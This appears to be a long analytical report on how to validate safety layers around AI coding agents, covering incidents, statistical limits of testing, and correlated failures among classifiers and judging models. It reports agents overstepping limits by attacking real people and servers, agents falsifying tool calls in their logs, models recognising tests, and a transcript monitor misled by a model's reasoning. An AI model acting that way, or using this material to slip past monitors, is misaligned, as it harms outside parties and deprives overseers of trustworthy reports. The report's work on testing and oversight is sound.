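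A related incident involved no misconfiguration, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access for a similar exercise. An engineer checking the network settings would have found them as intended. Even so, UK AISI found that agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

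### "Would have blocked the behaviors"

Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. In July it added that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". This is a validation claim because it concerns how safeguards would perform in a real situation that nobody had designed them for. The July post gives no test results to support the claim.

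In September Anthropic reported what several of its protections did when it ran them over the transcripts of the first three incidents:

| Protection | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code's judging model (auto mode) | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
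| Internal monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had admitted causing harm |

The claim is well supported for the hacking classifiers, because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. It is doubtful for auto mode, which would probably have stopped two of the three attacks. The most worrying result is the monitor's, although the monitor isn't one of the safeguards that ship with the models. Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

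Running a safeguard over an old transcript cannot fully establish what would have happened if the safeguard had been active. An agent that is blocked may try something else, and in a few replays Mythos 5 often did, though only in simple ways. The classifiers also had an easy task because they reacted to the prompt itself, which announced an attack. Anthropic partly addressed this by scoring the actions separately, but they still came from a model that had been told to hack. An agent that starts with an ordinary software task and drifts into someone else's server might behave quite differently.

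A better test would rerun the same exercises from the start with the same models, a named version of every safeguard switched on, and an imitation internet inside a sealed network. The agents would be free to respond to each block. Testers would count the runs in which a stand-in for an outside company suffered harm, because the share of actions flagged is a poor indicator of that harm. They would repeat the test with ordinary tasks that cannot be completed honestly, and with one safeguard at a time deliberately misconfigured. They would also measure how often the same settings interrupt legitimate work, because customers switch off safeguards that get in their way.

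Even a perfect result would apply only to models that ship with these safeguards. Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without the hacking classifiers.

### Open-ended tasks and changing parts

The owner of a coding agent cannot list the tasks its users will think of or the methods the agent will try, whereas an aircraft designer can at least list the kinds of landing an aircraft will make. For example, while trying to publish its package, Mythos 5 looked for an email account, then a phone number to register one, then money to pay for the phone number. A test plan is unlikely to have included those steps. Anthropic acknowledges that before these incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its intended scope.

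An instruction can also lose its effect during a long task. Anthropic inserted into the Mythos 5 transcript a reminder that only named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a validation exercise using ten-minute tasks would reveal little about them.

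Asking the agent how it would behave doesn't help much. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK incident with a simulated internet and edited the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that its target was a real person. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 such edits, it attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

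The parts of a coding agent also change often. It may get a new model, a new rule file and three new tools in a month, while an aircraft keeps its braking logic for years. Small changes in training can matter and still go unnoticed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them without certain exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task has a legitimate obstacle. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

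### Models that recognise a test

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, which may not be true if the model can tell them apart.

Many models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Telling a model in its instructions that it is talking to real users has limited effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in a test.

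A model that recognizes a test might behave better because it thinks someone is assessing it, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues met both problems when they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, but the researchers could not tell how much of the change came from better alignment. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might or might not be more careful with a real network.

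Researchers still disagree about how far a model's recognition that it is being tested changes its behaviour. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to open-weight models and found small effects at most. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined refusals. In its closest matched comparison, a remark about safety testing raised the refusal rate by about 4 percentage points, and a remark about capability testing made no clear difference.

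The studies with small effects are weak evidence about agents, however, because refusing a request takes one step and an agent's task may take a thousand. They also examined what models write, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones by measuring the internal activity of six open-weight models, yet at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The internal measure barely predicted which answers would mention a test. They also note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

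A developer can compare how often a model says it is being tested in evaluations with how often it says so in real use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. A large gap is a warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because, as the report acknowledges, a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

An agent's ability to recognise tests is a serious problem for only some layers of a safeguard stack. A rule that blocks writing outside the project folder gives the same result whether or not the agent suspects a test, so engineers can validate it with a list of realistic commands. Recognition matters when the evidence depends on what the agent chooses to do, such as how often it proposes something harmful or how hard it tries to get around a block. The example company should rely as little as it can on good behaviour seen only in tests, and observe the agent doing its ordinary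 work with the safeguards on.

### What the example company could claim

To claim validation in Boehm's sense, the company has to name the intended use, explain where the requirements came from, and describe how it looked for false assumptions. Its claim might read:

> We checked whether the safeguards on release 4.2 of our coding agent, with rule file 17 and the December version of the judging model, are suitable for maintaining our private repositories without production passwords. Four engineers who use the agent and two outside reviewers, none of whom wrote the rules, drew up the requirements and the list of threats, and we publish both. From 1 to 21 December the agent did its normal work with every safeguard on, and the reviewers examined a random sample of the actions that the safeguards allowed and stopped. In a sealed copy of our network, we also gave it impossible tasks and false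 descriptions of its surroundings, and deliberately left one exit open. These trials revealed three missing requirements. We added them and repeated the trials, but there are probably others that we have not thought of. The agent mentioned being tested in 6% of trial runs and 1% of normal runs, and may have recognised other trials without mentioning it. We have not validated the safeguards for other work, for tools added since, or against an attacker who knows our rules. If we change the model, the rules or the tools, this claim will not apply until we repeat the trials.

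## What test results support

Trials of a safeguard stack reveal missing requirements and also produce counts. The example company would like to publish one of these counts, zero misses in 600 tests, but customers care about the miss rate in use. If several conditions hold, a short calculation converts the count into an upper limit on that rate.

### The limit from tests without a miss

If the stack's true miss rate is p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a clean run of 600 tests would happen about once in 400 attempts, so the company's result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If p were 0.1%, a clean run would happen 55% of the time, so the result gives no reason to rule that rate out.

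By convention, statisticians rule out every p for which a clean run would have a probability of 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the tests rule out miss rates above about 3/n. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above this limit, the tests would reveal at least one miss at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular stack's miss rate is below the limit also depends on what people knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

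The last column below assumes the 100 harmful proposals a month that the example agent makes.

| Tests without a miss | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Misses a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 311 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 58 |
| 600 | 0.50% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.12 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this calculation to criticise a rule that gives an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals. It also warns that limiting the miss rate per action does not limit the total number of misses. At a miss rate of 0.5%, 1,000 harmful actions would produce about five misses, and the chance of at least one would be 99.3%.

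The 600 tests also have to be actions that the stack should stop. If the company had instead sampled 600 actions from ordinary work, where 100 of every 5,000 are harmful, the sample would contain about 12 harmful actions. Stopping all of them would not rule out a miss rate of 22%.

### How agents break the conditions

The calculation assumes independent trials. Suppose the company's testers thought of 20 harmful actions and wrote 30 versions of each. If the stack treats all versions of an action alike, the company has in effect run only 20 tests, and the limit is 13.9% instead of 0.5%. Most test sets probably fall between these two cases. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures leads to "seriously misplaced confidence".

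The tests also have to resemble the harmful actions that arise in use, but engineers tend to test for the problems they had in mind when they built the safeguards. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a set of fixed checks on file changes proposed by a coding agent. When another vendor's model wrote 124 new cases blind, the checks let through 35 of the 79 that contained a planted fault. Combining the checks' results differently let through just as many, because no check covered those faults.

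The test results apply only if the company deploys the same stack that it tested. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that an agent's risks change when it gets a new model, more tools or different credentials. Repairs also change the stack. If one test had revealed a miss, engineers might have fixed the cause and started counting again from zero. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix made no difference. On that basis, one miss in 600 tests would raise the limit to about 0.8%.

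Removing a layer also changes the stack. If a person was rejecting the agent's bad actions during the trial, a clean record is evidence about that person but poor evidence about how the agent would do without that person, which is usually what the company wants to know.

Test results also depend on correct scoring. If an automatic scorer recognises only 80% of misses, the limit from 600 clean tests rises to 0.62%. If the scorer overlooks the same actions as the judging model, a clean result is very weak evidence. Blocked actions are harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened without the block. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem for self-driving cars. If a monitor makes the car brake and the car stays safe, that does not show the braking was necessary, so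 analysts have to reconstruct the journey without it.

Finally, the count depends on accurate logs, and some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident falsified tool calls in their logs. Even an accurate log may not be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log records failures without separating misses from false alarms, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

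The company can protect its logs and freeze a release during testing, but it has much less control over whether next year's harmful actions will resemble this year's tests. This assumption therefore deserves the most space in any published claim.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Clean test results become less informative as failures become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses about a model: that it gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts, or to 1 in 2,000. If a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, produces no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77. For someone who started with even odds, its probability falls from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower the probability of the higher rate to about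 7%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones.

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

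Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but engineers can test quickly. With one input a day in use and ten tests a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years. A safeguard stack is closer to this case than to a flight computer. The example agent proposes about three harmful actions a day, and a computer could put thousands of test actions through the rules and the judging model overnight. So the company could run 30,000 tests and aim for a limit of 1 in 10,000 per action, but it would struggle to think of 30,000 harmful actions that are realistic and really different from one another.

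Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what people should believe after a period without failures. They used Bayesian inference, in which an observer expresses existing beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will also run for the next t hours without failing is then

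t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After three months without a failure, an observer with no other evidence should give only even odds that the next three months will also pass without one. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours of failure-free operation.

Strong prior beliefs would reduce the amount of failure-free testing needed, but the assessor has to justify them. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in those odds before the tests begin.

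### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often have some prior evidence, such as a proof or a good record with similar software, but never enough to justify a full prior, which requires an opinion about every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can state only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The assessor then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable result.

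Suppose a proof gives the example company 90% confidence that its policy engine never lets through an action that a rule forbids. The company has no opinion about how often the engine fails if the proof is wrong. The engine then passes 600 tests. Let u be the probability that a faulty engine would pass 600 tests. The probability that this engine will pass 600 more is

(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

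The company doesn't know u, so it uses the worst-case value, about 0.49, which gives a result of 97.4%. An observer with no prior evidence would have only even odds, so the proof has made a large difference.

The company has to state that the 97.4% depends on the 90%, which somebody has to defend. One failure would also reduce the guaranteed probability to zero, because the engine would then certainly be imperfect and the company has stated no belief about how imperfect it might be.

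When prior evidence is weak, cautious assumptions can also greatly increase the number of tests needed. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad calculated how many failure-free tests would justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 inputs correctly. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, requires 4,602 tests. If the assessor keeps only a coarse, three-part summary of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, 46,861 tests are required.

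The same approach can estimate how many new tests the old ones can replace after something changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a setting that its developers have reason to think is less hazardous. In that example, 1,000 earlier scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 new ones.

This reply to Littlewood and Strigini applies better to some of an AI agent's safeguard layers than to others. A policy engine might never fail on a property that has been proved for it, but no one can reasonably believe that a judging model will never fail, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured misses by theirs.

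### Less than 1 in 10,000 over three months

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for its robots. The safety case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helps to make.

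Thirty thousand clean tests of single actions would not support this claim, because one trial of the claim is a whole three-month deployment. One company would need 7,500 years to complete 30,000 such deployments. Thirty thousand companies could complete them in three months plus the lifetime of their robots, but they would all have to use the same configuration for similar work. Their failures would also not be independent, because the companies would share a model.

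The claim therefore has to rest on a model of how harm arises. A simple one multiplies three quantities:

- the number of harmful actions the agent proposes in three months
- the stack's miss rate
- the chance that a missed action leads to unacceptable harm

The expected number of unacceptable harms is the number of harmful actions the agent proposes, multiplied by the miss rate and by the share of misses that lead to unacceptable harm. The probability of at least one such harm cannot be higher than this number. The example agent proposes 300 harmful actions in three months. Its 600 tests put an upper limit of 0.5% on the miss rate, and at that rate the safeguards would miss an average of 1.5 of the 300. To keep the expected number of unacceptable harms under 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 15,000 misses could lead to unacceptable harm, and the tests don't measure that share. If the share were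 1 in 100, the miss rate would have to be below 1 in 30,000, and the company would need about 90,000 tests without a miss to show that it was.

Each quantity needs its own evidence, and the model may omit a route to harm, such as many small permitted changes that are dangerous together. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their case neither derives the figure of 1 in 10,000 nor assesses confidence in it. They wrote the case to try out a method, and do not argue that the agent is safe to deploy. A real company that published the same claim should also give readers the derivation.

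### Attackers who adapt

A miss rate from a fixed set of tests is an average over that set, and an attacker can choose actions differently from the testers. Against a stack with a 0.5% miss rate, an attacker who made 139 varied attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success. An attacker who learned from each blocked attempt would probably need fewer. If all the misses are of one kind, an attacker who discovers it can succeed every time, even though the average miss rate is 0.5%.

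An adversary can also wait until the tests are over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an adversary that leaves the system's behaviour unchanged until the evaluator approves it, and only then interferes. Let H be the number of tasks that nobody inspects after approval. Let p be the usual rate of harmful events and v the rate once the adversary interferes. If the evaluator approves an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of additional harmful events is at least

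H(v − p)(1 − γ)

With 300 tasks, a rise from 0.5% to 50%, and a 95% chance of approval, that comes to about 141 events. The expression does not include the number of tests, so a company cannot reduce the harm by running more tests if it still approves unattacked systems equally often. It can reduce the harm by monitoring the agent after approval and being ready to withdraw that approval, because Singh's result assumes that approval is permanent.

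Testers who adapt their attacks can provide better evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives an example in which a team's attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the attack fails once, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark for a rare harm might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the team would succeed equally often against both kinds of system, its failure provides no evidence. A company that reports a failed attack should therefore also report how the same team did against a stack with known weaknesses.

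This evidence still concerns one team, and no sample of past attacks can establish how much stronger the next attacker will be.

### Guidance on evaluating safeguards

Recent guidance addresses the requirement and the attacker before the number of tests. Under the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, developers should first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. Developers should then gather evidence, plan how to reassess the safeguards after deployment, and explain why all of this is sufficient.

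Developers follow parts of this approach in their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn readers not to assume that their judging models' results on one kind of case apply to another. Anthropic also now requires testers to check the sandbox before every evaluation, which helps protect the conditions that any count depends on.

Barrett and colleagues give more detail about attackers. Their draft lists what the attacker can read and do. The measure is the share of planted harmful changes that the safeguards stop while keeping false alarms sustainable. The attack team learns what the safeguards rejected and tries again. After any update to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions, the agent may only propose changes until the company repeats the validation.

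Hsu and colleagues propose that banks issue each agent a profile with an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. The profile would distinguish what the bank only asserts, what it has tested in its own environment, and what an independent assessor has tested. A bank could not issue a profile for an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, however good the agent's average performance is.

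This guidance gives readers enough information to see which attackers a test result covers, but it does not make that result a limit on what any attacker could do.

### What the company could claim

The strongest defensible version of "there was no miss in 600 tests" keeps the ordinary miss rate apart from the result against attackers:

From 1 to 21 December, we tested the safeguards on release 4.2 of our coding agent with 600 harmful actions, each of which would have deleted or disclosed company data. We used rule file 17, the December version of the judging model and no human reviewer. Outside engineers who had not seen our rules wrote the actions separately, based on incidents and near misses in repositories like ours. The safeguards stopped all 600. Two people checked every result against the state of the test network and against logs that the agent cannot alter. If harmful actions in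 real use resemble these, and if one miss would not have made another more likely, we have 95% confidence that the safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 200. At that limit, about six harmful actions a year would get through. The 1 in 200 limit does not apply to an attacker who adapts to our safeguards. In a separate exercise, we told an attack team whenever the safeguards blocked an action, and the team got a harmful action through in 3 of 20 two-day attempts. We have not measured how much damage a miss would do. Both results apply only to this configuration, and we will repeat the exercises whenever we change the model, the rules or the tools.

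## When the miss rates of several layers may be multiplied

The example company tested its whole stack at once, but companies often test one layer at a time and calculate the combined rate. The claim that two layers which each stop 90% of harmful actions together stop 99% usually comes from this calculation. Each layer misses 10%, and 10% of 10% is 1%. The multiplication is correct only if the second layer is no more likely to miss the actions that the first layer missed than to miss other harmful actions. Research on redundant software in the 1980s and measurements of AI safeguards in 2026 both suggest that this condition often fails.

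### The formula for two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers on the same set of harmful actions, and suppose that either layer can block an action on its own. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is positive if the layers tend to miss the same actions, negative if they tend to miss different ones, and 0 if their misses are independent.

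The formula is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If a miss counts as 1 and a stop as 0, the covariance of the two layers' results is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each layer's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is its miss rate. When ρ = 0, the second term disappears and the joint miss rate is p₁p₂, so anyone who multiplies two miss rates is assuming that ρ = 0.

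For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The last column below is calculated for the example agent, which makes 100 harmful proposals a month.

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Harmful actions past both layers each month |
|---|---|---|
| −1/9 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | about 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 3 |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | about 5 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

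The two 90% figures therefore show only that the pair stops between 90% and 100%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the layers' misses, which most people would call weak, nearly doubles the number of joint misses compared with independent layers.

The formula does not hold for commands that the example agent's rule layer allows outright, because the judging model cannot block them.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

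In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped this would make software very reliable, because if two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the rates multiply and both versions fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers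 with those of another, heavily tested version.

Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. One fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can decide this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed.

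Knight and Leveson tested one small application and said they did not know whether the result extended to others. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent correlated failures. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers and again found many shared failures.

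### How difficulty makes separate layers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that such failures can arise without any contact between programmers, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Let d be the probability that a layer built in a certain way misses a particular harmful action. Two layers built separately in that way both miss the action with probability d². Averaging over all harmful actions gives

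average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right is the product of the two miss rates. The variance cannot be negative, so the joint miss rate is higher than the product unless every action is equally hard.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions each month and two layers check each one. Each layer misses 2.5% of the 80 easy actions and 40% of the 20 hard ones, or ten actions on average. If their misses are independent within each group, both layers miss the same action about 3.25 times a month, and nearly all of those actions are hard. Multiplying their overall 10% miss rates would give only one such action a month, even though neither layer influences the other.

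*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions built by different methods, where an action that is hard for one layer may be easy for the other. The variance in the equation becomes the covariance between the two layers' difficulties, which can be negative. For example, if a rule layer's only misses are 20% of the 50 disguised commands and a judging model's only misses are 20% of the other 50, each misses 10% overall and no command gets past both.

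These models explain why multiplying miss rates can give the wrong result, but they don't provide a corrected figure, because the difficulty of individual inputs is hard to estimate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the Eckhardt and Lee model essentially conceptual for that reason.

Reliability engineers often use a cruder correction called the beta factor, β. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes it as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. In a simple version for two layers with the same miss rate p,

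joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. If p is 10% and β is 10%, the joint miss rate is about 1.8%, nearly twice the product of the two layers' miss rates. If better engineering reduces p to 1% while β stays the same, the joint miss rate falls to about 0.11%, which is about eleven times the product. As the layers improve, shared causes account for a larger fraction of the remaining misses.

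### Yang's measurements of rules and judging models

Yang's October 2026 paper measures how often layers around AI agents miss the same actions. It uses 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer is a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four are judging models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Each layer assessed every action separately, and Yang counted how many harmful actions got past both layers in each pair.

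| Pair | Miss rates alone | Product | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judging model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judging models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The product is a good prediction for the first pair but a poor one for the second, in which the two judging models each missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed. All six pairs of judging models had clearly correlated misses, while Yang detected no correlation in any of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judging model.

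Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. On the stricter of two ways of counting misses, two judging models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, the rules with one judging model to 1.9 to 2.1, and all five layers together to about 2.8. Choosing judging models from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with each other.

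The cause of the overlap is uncertain. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of it, depending on how a miss is defined and which other layers help measure difficulty. The rest could come from a blind spot that language models share, or from difficulty that the measure didn't detect.

A layer's miss rate alone is a poor guide to what the layer adds. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judging models. A company could truthfully report this improvement in the rule layer even though the same harmful actions still got past the stack.

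Low correlation isn't enough either. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections its developers had used to tune or patch it. In a third, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules did not target, it missed 52.9% (46 of 87). A layer that misses about half of all harmful actions will at best roughly halve its partner's misses, unless the two tend to miss different actions. Yang also tried another team's collection of risky commands, on which every layer missed more than half. In pairs that included the rule layer, the overlap in misses on that collection was only about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap.

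#### Escalations and substituted models

The layers could also answer "review", which passes the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. Changing how escalations were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. For example, GPT-5.5 went from the most accurate judging model to an ordinary one. All four judging models missed the same five harmful actions if escalations counted as catches, and the same 19 if they did not.

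The table above counts escalations as catches. If they are counted as misses, the two judging models together missed 35 actions, while the pair with the rule layer still missed seven. The right count depends on what the reviewer does with an escalated action. The testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through, so a company should not count escalations as catches without testing its own reviewers.

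Yang also found that the older Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the answers in 50 of the 112 batches sent to Claude Opus 5, one of the judging models. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each reply. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection but 32% in the rule layer's own benchmark. A company that did not record the model name could publish a joint miss rate for a pair of layers it had only partly tested.

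### Why "no coupling detected" does not establish independence

Seven joint misses in 560 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.6% for the true rate. This interval includes the product, 1.4%, but also rates almost twice as high.

Yang therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any substantial dependence. The test uses an odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action the other has missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other has stopped. Independence gives a ratio of 1. Before collecting new verdicts from the three Claude models, Yang decided that a ratio between 0.5 and 2 would be close enough to independence. None of the four pairs that included the rule layer passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the plausible range was 0.31 to 10.02, so the data could not exclude a tenfold increase in the odds.

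All four pairs passed a second, looser test, but so did a pair of judging models whose misses were clearly correlated. Yang concluded that the test could not certify independence.

More data on joint misses would help, but it accumulates slowly because good layers rarely miss the same action. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions of extremely reliable software fail independently.

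Multiplication is therefore of little use as evidence. A company has no basis for assuming ρ = 0 unless it has tested the two layers together, and tests thorough enough to justify multiplying already measure the joint miss rate, which the company can report instead. Multiplication is still useful for planning, for instance to decide which pairs of layers are worth testing.

A safeguard's design can sometimes guarantee independence. Suppose the company selects one in five approved actions at random and holds them for a thorough check. Random selection cannot be correlated with the judging model's mistakes, so if the model misses 10% of harmful actions, on average 80% of those misses, or 8% of all harmful actions, will escape the extra check. The reviewers' mistakes may still be correlated with the model's, because both may find the same actions hard to judge.

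None of Yang's results cover an adaptive adversary, who would look for the actions that both layers miss.

### Three quantities called diversity

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied safeguards that prevent a language model from answering harmful requests. Their paper, from August, distinguishes three quantities that people call the diversity of a stack:

- whether the same harmful requests succeed against each safeguard when an attacker adapts separately to each one
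- whether two safeguards fail on the same input
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack

The two-layer formula describes the second quantity. A correlation from the first quantity cannot be used in this formula, because the attacker may have worded the request differently for each safeguard. Neither the first quantity nor the second determines the third.

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around an open model from 2023 and used 100 harmful requests, repeating the experiment three times. One safeguard stopped almost everything in the main trials, so they also tested the other six without it:

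| Measure for the six safeguards | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| Prediction from separate tests | 47% |
| Assembled stack | 57% |

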